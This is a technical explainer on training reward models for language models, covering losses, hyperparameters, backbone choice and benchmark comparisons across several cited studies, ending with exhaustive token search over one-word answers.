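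Scores from different reward models are not comparable. Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text from their own backbone by having each one score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Because the score ranges could differ widely, they converted the scores to ranks within each prompt and averaged the ranks.

An offset shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which compares responses to a single prompt. Filtering training data is riskier, because a rule that keeps every response with a reward above 2.0 could keep nearly everything for some prompts and nothing for others. It is safer to keep the best response to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, some algorithms remove the offset by subtracting the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. PPO instead trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and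 that network has to learn the offsets.

### The training procedure

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 backbones with between 0.5 and 10.3 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models from a smaller set of backbones, varying the data and settings. Along with the other controlled studies, they followed much the same procedure:

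1. Load the backbone, replace the vocabulary layer with a reward head, and choose between full training and LoRA.
2. Put the prompt and each response into the format that the backbone expects, and set a maximum length. The limit was 1,024 tokens for Christian and colleagues, 4,096 for Driss and colleagues and about 16,000 for Liu and colleagues.
3. Score both responses in every pair of a batch and average the losses. Ahrabian and colleagues used a batch size of 64, and Driss and colleagues used 128 pairs.
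4. Update the weights with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Driss and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Christian and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁵ with LoRA.
5. Test the model on held-out pairs as training proceeds. Ahrabian and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy.
6. Repeat the run with other learning rates and keep the best model. Ahrabian and colleagues searched ten values for each backbone, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

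The held-out set in step 5 can be too small to separate similar checkpoints. Driss and colleagues used 100 examples to decide when to stop training. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error on 100 pairs is 4.6 percentage points. They selected on loss, which carries more information than accuracy, but a set this small is still more useful for detecting a run that has gone badly wrong than for choosing between two good ones.

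Liu and colleagues used batches of 256 with a decaying learning rate in their early experiments, then batches of 10,240 with a constant rate for the final models. The larger batches saved about 35% of the training compute without changing the final performance. One pass over their 26 million pairs takes about 2,500 updates at the larger size and about 100,000 at the smaller.

Pairs need more careful grouping when the teacher has compared several responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. If the pairs are scattered across batches, the model trains on each response eight separate times in one pass over the data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI instead kept each prompt's comparisons together, in batches of 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

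### One pass over the data or two

Reward models are usually trained for a single epoch, meaning one pass over the data. OpenAI reported in 2022 that further epochs quickly overfitted its 6-billion-parameter reward model and clearly worsened the validation loss. *RLBFF* (2025) still gives overfitting as the reason for stopping after one epoch.

Malik and colleagues tested the custom by training for one, two and three epochs. The table gives average scores on RewardBench 2.

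| Backbone | Preference data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

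A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest. A third never improved on the second. Some of the differences are too small to trust, since two runs listed with the same backbone, data, learning rate and number of epochs scored 60.0 and 59.1. The gain of 0.3 points for Qwen could easily be chance, but the gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points for Tulu probably are not. After this sweep, Malik and colleagues tried only one and two epochs in their other experiments. They then picked the best reward model for each of the eighteen combinations of backbone and data, and eight of those models had trained for two epochs.

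The disagreement with OpenAI may arise partly because OpenAI reported validation loss, while RewardBench 2 mostly measures accuracy, and one can improve while the other worsens. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly with a gap of 1 and the other 30% wrongly by the same gap. Its average loss is 0.61. If a second epoch doubles every gap, accuracy stays at 70% but the loss rises to 0.73, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) fits this account. Its reward models were trained until validation accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs, and accuracy did not fall significantly even in runs of five epochs.

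Overfitting is still a danger with teacher-labelled data. By the second epoch the model ranks most training pairs correctly, so the mislabelled pairs supply a growing share of the update. A developer can save a checkpoint after each epoch and compare the checkpoints on held-out pairs, preferably ones that people have checked. If the teacher labelled the test pairs too, a model that has learned the teacher's mistakes will score higher on pairs that contain the same mistakes.

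### Moving to another backbone

Swapping the backbone can take a one-line code change. If the rest of the set-up no longer fits, few of the resulting errors stop the program, and the new reward model still produces plausible numbers.

Chat models are trained on conversations in a particular chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends. These markers differ between model families, so a Llama model given text in Qwen's template would have to learn what the unfamiliar markers mean from the preference data. Changing the template after the reward model has been trained does more damage, because the head then receives hidden states unlike those it was trained on. Base models have had no chat training, so the developer has to choose a template and use it consistently.

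Templates can also lead to duplicate tokens. Llama's template includes a start-of-text token, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may add another. Skywork's example code for its reward models removes any duplicate.

Locating the end of the response causes subtler errors. Shorter responses in a batch are filled out with padding tokens, so the code must find the last real token in each. Older versions of Hugging Face's Transformers library took the token just before the first padding token. That fails if the developer reuses the end-of-turn marker as padding, a common choice when a tokenizer defines no padding token. The first such marker comes at the end of the system message or the user's prompt, so the code reads the score before the response begins. Both responses then get the same score, their gradients cancel, and the loss stays at ln 2, or about 0.693. A loss near that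 value is normal at the start of training but is a warning sign if it never changes.

A padding error that appears only after training is harder to notice. If the code reads the final position in the batch, only the longest response is scored correctly, and the others get scores read from padding. A response's score will then depend on what else is in the batch. Scoring a few responses both alone and in a mixed batch reveals the error, since the two scores for each response should match apart from rounding.

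The maximum length also needs checking, because tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If the prompt alone exceeds the limit and the software cuts from the end, both inputs in a pair become identical and provide no training signal. If only the longer response is cut, its missing end marker signals that it was longer. If the teacher favours long answers, the reward model could then learn to prefer unfinished text. Liu and colleagues chose a limit of about 16,000 tokens to fit most of their samples.

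Low numerical precision can make training fail almost entirely. Many developers use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. AdamW changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ the change is lost to rounding and the weight never moves. Driss and colleagues used mixed precision, which avoids this by applying updates to a 32-bit copy of the weights. Rounding can also create ties between scores. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20. Computing the final score in 32 bits helps.

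Some problems are specific to one model family. Gemma 2 limits the size of its attention values, which the default attention code in the Transformers library did not support when the model came out. On the page for its Gemma-2-27B reward model, Skywork warned that this default could significantly degrade performance and told users to select another implementation.

The learning rate needs a separate search for each backbone. In Malik and colleagues' sweep, raising it from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered the Tulu reward model's score by 4.4 points after one epoch and by 10.6 after two. A developer who tuned the rate on one backbone and reused it on another could mistake such a drop for a weakness in the second backbone. Ahrabian and colleagues avoided this by searching separately for each of their 40 backbones. *RLBFF* also reports a search over three learning rates for each model.

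A full search over training settings takes a lot of compute for large models. Malik and colleagues ran most of their sweeps on Tulu 3 8B SFT and used only the best combinations at 70B, so their 70B models may not have had ideal settings. Settings that work at one size can fail at another. OpenAI found that its 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates, while training at 175B was less stable.

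Christian and colleagues kept every setting the same for their Llama and Gemma reward models. They wanted to trace differences in values to the backbone, and changing the settings would have added a second possible cause. However, the shared settings may suit one backbone better than the other.

Data weights may not need to be relearned when the backbone changes. Driss and colleagues learned a weight for each preference pair with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, then reused the weights to train larger ones, with improved results. All of these models came from the Qwen2.5 family, so this is weaker evidence for reusing the weights in a different family.

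The backbone also affects how the reward model can be used. Malik and colleagues tested PPO only with reward models that had the same tokenizer as the policy, because other combinations are complicated to implement.

### Other losses and heads

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the winner of each pair. Multi-attribute regression also uses the ratings. The head becomes a matrix *W* with one column for each attribute, such as correctness or verbosity, and training minimises the squared error between predictions and ratings:

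*L* = average over the *n* attributes of (predicted rating − given rating)², where the predictions are *hW*

Fitting the head to ratings fixes a scale and a zero point for the reward, which the Bradley-Terry loss cannot do. The method suits teachers that already rate responses, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, but it depends on the teacher using the same scale across prompts.

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning still need a single number, so the developer has to merge the predictions. Ahrabian and colleagues used a weighted sum. They searched a grid of weights in steps of 0.05 and kept the combination that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. With hypothetical weights of 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and −0.2 for verbosity, a response with predicted ratings of 3.4, 3.8 and 1.5 scores 4.78. A wordier response with ratings of 3.6, 3.9 and 3.5 scores 4.58, although it is rated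 more helpful and more correct. The merged model is again an ordinary scalar reward model, because multiplying *W* by the vector of weights gives a single vector the same size as *w*. The developer can still change the weights without retraining the network. Ahrabian and colleagues note that regression models have led the RewardBench leaderboard at several points.

A margin term is a smaller change that keeps some information about how much better the chosen response is. The loss becomes −ln σ(*c* − *r* − *m*), where σ is the sigmoid and *m* is larger for pairs with a clearer winner. In 2023, Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models with margins based on how strongly annotators preferred one response. With scores of 1.2 and 0.5, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.403 to 0.854 and the factor that scales the update from 0.332 to 0.574, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly. With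 teacher labels, the margin could come from the difference in ratings.

Score centring addresses the missing zero point, usually by adding a small penalty such as 0.01 × (*c* + *r*)² to the loss. For scores of 1.2 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.029. Shifting them to 0.35 and −0.35 keeps the same gap and reduces the penalty to zero. The penalty keeps scores from drifting and makes them easier to use in RL. However, zero then means roughly the average quality of the responses to that prompt, so a response that scores 0.5 among poor alternatives may still be worse than one that scores −0.5 among excellent ones.

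In Generalizable Reward Models (2024), Yang and colleagues kept the backbone's vocabulary layer alongside the reward head and added a regulariser that preserves the hidden states' ability to generate text, according to Christian and colleagues. They did this because a randomly initialised head sends poor gradients into the backbone early in training, which can damage features that the model would need on unfamiliar prompts. Christian and colleagues suggest that the regulariser may also preserve more of the backbone's values.

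Liu and colleagues report that treating reward modelling as binary classification, as Sun and colleagues (2024) do, outperformed the Bradley-Terry model when the annotations contained errors. This makes it an obvious candidate for teacher-labelled data.

Modified losses have not reliably improved reward models, though. Liu and colleagues compared reward models derived from Gemma-2-27B, including several with modified losses or architectures. Their own earlier model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, had the highest average over seven benchmarks, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. Some margins were small, however. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 averaged 71.0 against the Skywork model's 71.2, and scored higher on the original RewardBench, 95.0 to 94.3. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues reported a score of 76.7 for QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which uses quantile regression to predict a distribution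 of rewards, and 75.3 for the Skywork model.

Liu and colleagues limit their claim to this model series and say it does not extend to all modifications. The comparison also covers finished models from different developers, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss. Still, the gaps of 0.2 and 1.4 points are smaller than the 3.2 points that Liu and colleagues gained from human curation under their full protocol. Their released models use the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

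## How much the backbone changes accuracy

The backbone can change a reward model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, even between backbones of about the same size trained on the same data. No backbone family is always best, because the ranking also depends on the preference data, the loss and the benchmark.

Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 backbones on one small dataset with human labels. Malik and colleagues used fewer backbones but varied the data, and a teacher model labelled most of their pairs. Liu and colleagues trained seven backbones on their 26 million curated pairs.

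### Forty backbones on one small dataset

In December 2024, about half of the top 30 reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard had a Llama 3 backbone. Ahrabian and colleagues tested whether developers were losing accuracy by defaulting to Llama. They trained 40 chat models from ten publishers on Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which contains about 10,000 pairs of responses with human ratings and preferences. They made two reward models from each backbone, one with the Bradley-Terry loss on the preferences and the other with multi-attribute regression on the ratings, and tested both on the original RewardBench.

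The table compares the Llama model in each size group with the best backbone in that group.

| Size group | Loss | Llama backbone | Best backbone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 1B: 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B: 69.9 | 14.3 |
| Under 3B | Regression | Llama 3.2 1B: 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B: 78.6 | 10.8 |
| 3B to 6B | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 3B: 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B: 70.5 | 13.6 |
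| 3B to 6B | Regression | Llama 3.2 3B: 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B: 80.8 | 3.1 |
| Over 6B | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.1 8B: 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B: 76.1 | 7.4 |
| Over 6B | Regression | Llama 3.1 8B: 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B: 88.1 | 4.9 |

Ahrabian and colleagues summarise these gains as 3 to 14%. The size groups are broad, and Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B, so size may explain part of the largest gain. Size can't explain much of that gain, because Qwen2.5 1.5B is only slightly larger than the Llama model and still beat it by 11 points when trained with the same loss.

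The Bradley-Terry results are less trustworthy than the regression results. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss, and some of the scores are barely above chance. Falcon3 10B came third of the 40 backbones with regression but joint 33rd with Bradley-Terry. The cause is probably the small dataset rather than the loss or the backbones. With the same loss and 26 million pairs, the Llama 3.2 3B reward model from Liu and colleagues scored 93.0 on the same benchmark, compared with 56.9 in Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments. The regression gains of 3 to 11 points are therefore a better guide to the effect of changing the backbone.

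Errors in RewardBench are unlikely to explain the differences. Ahrabian and colleagues sampled 50 of the comparisons that their ten best reward models most often got wrong and had three people judge each one. The majority agreed with the benchmark's label in 98% of cases.

### The same backbones on different data

Malik and colleagues used two sets of preference pairs, the GPT-4o-labelled Tulu 3 mix and Skywork's earlier mix of 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the average RewardBench 2 score of the best reward model from each combination.

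| Backbone | Tulu 3 mix | Skywork mix | Both mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

The effect of the backbone depends on the training data. Qwen is about six points behind Llama 3.1 8B when trained on either mix alone, but half a point ahead when trained on both. Combining the mixes helped every backbone, though it raised Qwen's better single-mix score by 8.8 points and Llama's by only 2.3. A developer who compared the two backbones on one mix would have rejected Qwen, even though it does as well as Llama on the combined data.

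More than half of Qwen's gain comes from the small Ties domain. Its Ties score rose 31.6 points, from 56.0 with the Skywork mix to 87.6 with both mixes, which adds 5.3 points to the six-domain average. Qwen's average over the other five domains still rises by 4.2 points, but only to 70.4, behind Llama's 72.1, so its half-point lead over all six depends on Ties. The interaction is real but smaller than it appears in the six-domain averages.

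Half a point is too small to count as a lead. Malik and colleagues list two Llama 3.1 8B Instruct runs with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, which scored 72.9 and 71.9. The scores from the repeated Tulu run mentioned earlier differed by 0.9. These pairs suggest a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between identical runs, though two pairs are too few for a reliable estimate. If that is right, two single runs would have to differ by about two points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

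Some domains depend more on the data than on the backbone. On Factuality, every 7B or 8B backbone scored between 69.1 and 75.4 with the Tulu mix and between 60.2 and 63.2 with the Skywork mix. The Skywork mix was better for Focus, where it raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 76.2 to 92.3. If a model's Factuality score is weak, it makes sense to check the preference pairs before replacing the backbone.

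### Skills that carry over from the backbone

Math scores depend much more on the backbone. With both mixes, the reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on Math, compared with 61.7 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 69.9 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Malik and colleagues note that the Qwen Instruct models are themselves strong at maths.

The Math domain has 183 prompts, so these scores correspond to 131 correct choices for Qwen, 113 for the small Llama and 128 for the 70B Llama. Qwen's lead of three prompts over the 70B model is too small to show that it judges maths better, but it does as well with a tenth of the parameters. Its lead of 18 prompts over the small Llama, which is the same size as Qwen, is stronger evidence of a real difference.

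Qwen had most of this advantage before post-training. Trained on the same preference data, the Qwen base model scored 68.3 on Math and the Llama base model scored 61.2. Liu and colleagues' reward models show the same pattern. Their smallest, built on Qwen3 0.6B, scored 71.6, while the one built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 59.6.

A scalar reward model can't redo a calculation before it scores a response, so it depends on the information the backbone's hidden state already contains about whether the steps are right. Preference pairs can teach the model to use that information, and enough pairs may also supply some of what is missing. Trained on the 26 million pairs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.6 on Math, about the same as Qwen3 8B at 77.0.

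Post-training the backbone can also change accuracy. With both mixes, Llama's Safety score rose from 82.7 using the base model to 89.6 using the Instruct model, while Qwen's fell from 83.1 to 79.8. The two Instruct models therefore differ by 9.8 points, although their base models differ by only 0.4.

### Size, family and generation

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest test of backbone size, because their reward models were all trained on the same dataset. The table leaves out their experimental model with flipped pairs, which reuses Llama 3.1 8B. The last three columns are domains of RewardBench 2.

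| Backbone | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench 2 | Factuality | Math | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 75.5 | 77.3 | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 74.7 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
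| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 81.2 |

Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy rises with model size, but the gains shrink. The three steps up in size add 4.3, 2.6 and 1.5 points to the seven-benchmark average. The gains also vary by domain. From 0.6B to 8B, Factuality rises by 21.6 points and Ties by 38.9, but Math by only 5.4. Larger models store more facts, which would help with spotting factual errors.

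The Llama results are harder to explain because the family's advantage over Qwen3 appears only at 8B. Llama 3.1 8B is 6.5 points above Qwen3 8B, but Llama 3.2 3B averages 77.1, about what we would expect from a Qwen3 model of that size, and Llama 3.2 1B is slightly below the Qwen trend. One possible reason is that Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning and distilling larger ones, so they are not just smaller versions of the 8B model. Another is that Liu and colleagues tracked the effect of their data with an early reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, so some of their choices may have suited that backbone.

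Malik and colleagues compared backbones at 8B and 70B. With both mixes, Llama Instruct scored 3.3 points higher at 70B than at 8B, and Tulu SFT scored 4.0 points higher. Switching from Tulu SFT to Llama Instruct at 8B added 4.6 points, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model. The post-training recipe therefore affected accuracy at least as much as a nearly ninefold increase in parameters.

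For Tulu, almost all of the benefit of size came from Ties. The average over the other five domains rose only from 69.7 at 8B to 70.0 at 70B, because a drop in Focus from 88.9 to 77.8 offset gains in Factuality and Math. Reusing settings from the 8B sweeps may have held the 70B model back.

The generation of a backbone can matter more than its size. In the regression results from Ahrabian and colleagues, the 7B chat models from Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released within about eight months, scored 75.2, 81.0 and 86.5. The 11.3-point gain across generations is larger than the 7.9-point gap between the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5.

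Newer Qwen models also had far more pretraining data, with 4 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 7B and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 7B. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B scored highest with 8 trillion. A newer model also isn't always better, since Llama 3 8B scored 84.3 and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 83.2.

Better preference data can improve accuracy more than a better backbone does. Skywork's earlier reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.1 on the seven benchmarks, and the new one with the same backbone averages 85.8. This gain of 16.7 points is larger than the gap between the best and worst backbones in the table above. Qwen3 1.7B trained on the new data averaged 75.2, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier 70B reward model, although the 70B model scored higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

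### Which family is best

Ahrabian and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 as reliable alternatives to Llama. Malik and colleagues single out the Llama 3.1 Instruct models as strong backbones, and Llama 3.1 8B has a clear lead in the results from Liu and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

The choice of benchmark may partly explain why Qwen and Llama rank differently across comparisons. A quarter of the original RewardBench score comes from reasoning, and 69% of the reasoning examples are about code. With regression, Qwen2.5 7B scored 90.7 on reasoning and Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.7. RewardBench 2 has no coding domain, and a third of its average comes from Safety and Focus, where Llama led Qwen by more than nine points in each with both mixes. But the benchmark can't be the full explanation, because Liu and colleagues also tested on the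 original RewardBench, and their Llama 3.1 8B model beat their Qwen3 8B model by 96.4 to 93.7.

The two studies' tuning may also have favoured different backbones. Ahrabian and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each backbone, while Malik and colleagues tuned mainly on Tulu 3 8B SFT. Settings that worked for Tulu were more likely to suit its close relative, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, than to suit Qwen.

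The amount of preference data differs too. A reward model trained on 10,000 pairs depends mostly on what its backbone has already learned, while one trained on hundreds of thousands can learn more from the pairs. The amount of data could therefore change how the backbones rank, and Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that some might behave differently with larger datasets.

The studies compared different sets of models. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3 rather than Qwen2.5. Neither they nor Malik and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 backbone in these comparisons, so the success of Llama 3.1 8B in their studies doesn't contradict the finding that Gemma 2 9B is better. Whether Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B ranks higher depends on the data and the benchmark. All the backbones date from 2025 or earlier, so these rankings are weak evidence about current models.

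### Backbones that read images

Reward models for images show a similar trade-off between backbone families. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2025) compared Qwen-VL and Intern-VL, two families that accept images and text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B averaged 80.2 on three benchmarks that involve images, compared with 72.1 for InternVL3 8B. On two text-only benchmarks, the Intern model led by 76.8 to 63.0.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger backbones bring diminishing returns and that models under 10B are an efficient choice. Their image results support this, with gains of only 0.8 points for InternVL3 from 2B to 8B and 0.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL from 7B to 32B. But each of these steps raised the text-only average by 6.1 points.

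The gap between the families was smaller in a separate experiment that used seven datasets with about 2.8 million pairs, where the Qwen model led by 2.9 points on images and trailed by 6.3 on text. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the two reward models' scores, the combination reached 82.6 on images, better than either model alone, and 80.7 on text, just below the Intern model's 81.1. Averaging therefore lets a developer combine two backbones with different strengths, but it requires running both. In a plain average, though, the model with the wider score range has more influence.

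A vision-language backbone may be a poor choice for a reward model that will only score text. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the same text pairs, language-only Qwen backbones did better on the text benchmarks than Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

### Which post-training stage to start from

Developers have traditionally started from an SFT model. Ahrabian et al. and Malik et al. both used the Tulu 3 8B checkpoints to test whether checkpoints from later training stages make better backbones. The first two columns of scores are from the original RewardBench and the last three are from RewardBench 2, so scores should only be compared within a column.

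| Backbone | Ahrabian, regression | Ahrabian, Bradley-Terry | Malik, Tulu 3 mix | Malik, Skywork mix | Malik, both mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.9 | – | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 84.2 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 81.6 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 80.2 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |

Both studies found that post-trained models are better backbones than base models. Ahrabian and colleagues found that five post-trained descendants of Llama 3.1 8B scored 7 to 11 points above the base model, with the largest gains in safety and tricky chat comparisons. Malik and colleagues found a smaller advantage on the combined data, 3 to 8 points for the Llama descendants and 5 points for Qwen. The gap may be smaller partly because the benchmarks differ, and partly because 350,000 preference pairs can teach a base model some of what it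 would have learned in post-training.

The studies report different effects on accuracy from training the backbone beyond SFT. In the regression results, accuracy falls by 2.6 points after DPO and by another 1.4 after RL. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that these stages concentrate on human alignment and slightly degrade other abilities. Reasoning fell most, from 85.8 to 78.5, which surprised them because the RL stage was meant to improve maths. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, got 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7 with both mixes, and these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

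In the single-mix results from Malik and colleagues, the SFT backbone leads by 0.7 to 1.5 points in each column, which seems to partly support the decline. However, they tuned this backbone the most and report the best run for each combination, so it had more chances to get a lucky score. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of four would be about 0.7 points above a typical run, which could account for much of the lead.

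Each study could be right about its own conditions. The loss in reasoning might come from judging code, which RewardBench 2 doesn't test. It might also matter only when preference data is scarce. The results from Malik and colleagues are also harder to interpret because Ai2 had already used the Tulu 3 preference pairs to train the DPO checkpoint. A reward model built on that checkpoint therefore had less to learn from the Tulu mix than one built on the SFT checkpoint.

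Equal averages can also hide changes in particular domains. With both mixes, Factuality rose from 73.3 after SFT to 75.2 after DPO and 76.4 after RL. Safety fell from 89.8 after SFT to 86.0 after DPO, then rose slightly to 86.4 after RL. Focus fell by about four points over the two stages. Ahrabian and colleagues also found a small drop in safety after DPO, from 84.9 to 82.3.

All of this evidence about later stages comes from one lineage. Meta also used DPO in training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Malik and colleagues found to be the best descendant of Llama 3.1 8B and Ahrabian and colleagues found to be the second best, one point behind Tulu SFT. The evidence therefore does not show that DPO generally damages a backbone. An SFT model is the safer starting point when the dataset is small. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, the choice between the stages hardly affects average accuracy,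 so a developer can choose on other grounds, such as how closely the reward model matches the policy.

### Predicting accuracy before training

Training every candidate backbone takes a lot of compute. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU-hours, so they also tested whether a developer could predict the results from published benchmark scores. They calculated how strongly scores on each of 33 common language-model benchmarks correlated with the accuracy of the 40 reward models.

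Several benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more. The highest was for ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool language models. Most of the benchmarks had correlations above about 0.32, the threshold for statistical significance with 40 models.

A developer needs to find the best backbones, though, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore measured the overlap between the top *k* backbones on a benchmark and the top *k* as reward models:

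overlap = (number of backbones in both lists) / *k*

If two of the top five models on a benchmark are also among the five best reward-model backbones, the overlap is 0.4. Choosing five of the 40 models at random would give an average overlap of 0.125. Even with ANLI, the overlap was low for short lists, and for many benchmarks the top-five overlap was below 0.4.

The correlations are high mainly because the 40 backbones differ so much. Their regression scores range from 53.9 to 88.1, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and almost any benchmark separates a 0.5B model from a 9B one. At a correlation of 0.8, the typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 standard deviations, or about 5 points. The ten best backbones are within about 7 points of each other, so an error of that size can easily put them in the wrong order.

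Combining benchmarks worked better. Ahrabian and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a form of regression that can set the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. Only five inputs kept a weight:

- MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which test coding
- ToxiGen, which tests the recognition of toxic text
- IFEval, which tests instruction following
- the number of parameters

For lists of five to ten backbones, the combined prediction raised the overlap by 18% on average compared with the single benchmark with the highest correlation.

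The advantage is probably smaller for new backbones, because Ahrabian and colleagues fitted the final elastic net to the same 40 backbones on which they measured the overlap. They used cross-validation only to choose its settings. The chosen inputs also resemble the test they predict. RewardBench has a safety category and a reasoning category made up mostly of code, so a regression fitted to RewardBench 2 might well select other inputs.

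Adding more benchmarks would probably not help much. Ahrabian and colleagues found that five components account for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores across the models, so most benchmarks repeat information from others.

They had more success when they added an estimate of each backbone's pretraining data. To make it, they measured the probability each backbone assigned to a million documents from five sources, including GitHub, books and Wikipedia. Adding the average for each source to the original five inputs cut the mean prediction error from 3.2 points to 1.7. But this doubled the number of inputs, and they could only estimate the pretraining data for some of the models, so the improvement may partly reflect overfitting.

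Benchmarks are therefore useful for ruling out weak backbones but not for choosing among strong ones, which a developer can do by training a few candidates and comparing them. The 4,500 GPU-hours covered 800 runs (40 backbones, two losses and ten learning rates), or less than six GPU-hours per run. At that rate, testing five candidates at ten learning rates with one loss would take under 300 GPU-hours on a dataset as small as HelpSteer2, and longer on a larger one. The trial should use the final data mix where possible, because Qwen 2.5 7B looked six points worse than Llama 3.1 8B until Malik and colleagues combined their two mixes.

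## Which values and tastes a reward model keeps from its backbone

Two reward models can have the same accuracy on a benchmark and still disagree about questions with no correct answer. Part of that disagreement comes from the backbone. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 score words about relationships higher than those built on Llama 3, and reward models also give slightly higher scores to text generated by their own backbone. Training on preference data weakens these tendencies, but the amount needed depends on the backbones and the training method.

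### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a way to look for such differences, which they call exhaustive token search. They took ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and a prompt that invites a very short answer: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each reward model, the search works as follows:

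1. Attach a single token to the prompt as if it were the whole response.
2. Run the reward model and record the score.
3. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top and bottom of the list.

The search scores every token in the vocabulary, so the top-ranked token is the highest-scoring one-token answer. Searching longer answers this way is impractical, since a two-token search with Gemma's vocabulary would take about 65 billion runs.

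Most of the vocabulary consists of word fragments, code, emoji and foreign words, but the highest-scoring tokens are usually readable. For a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, "LOVE" scored highest at 4.56, followed by "felicity" and more spellings of "love", with "Wonder" and "HOPE" a little lower. The lowest-scoring tokens, at around −9.5, included slurs, words for violence and some ordinary names for groups of people. Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores for these ordinary names may be a side effect of training for harmlessness.

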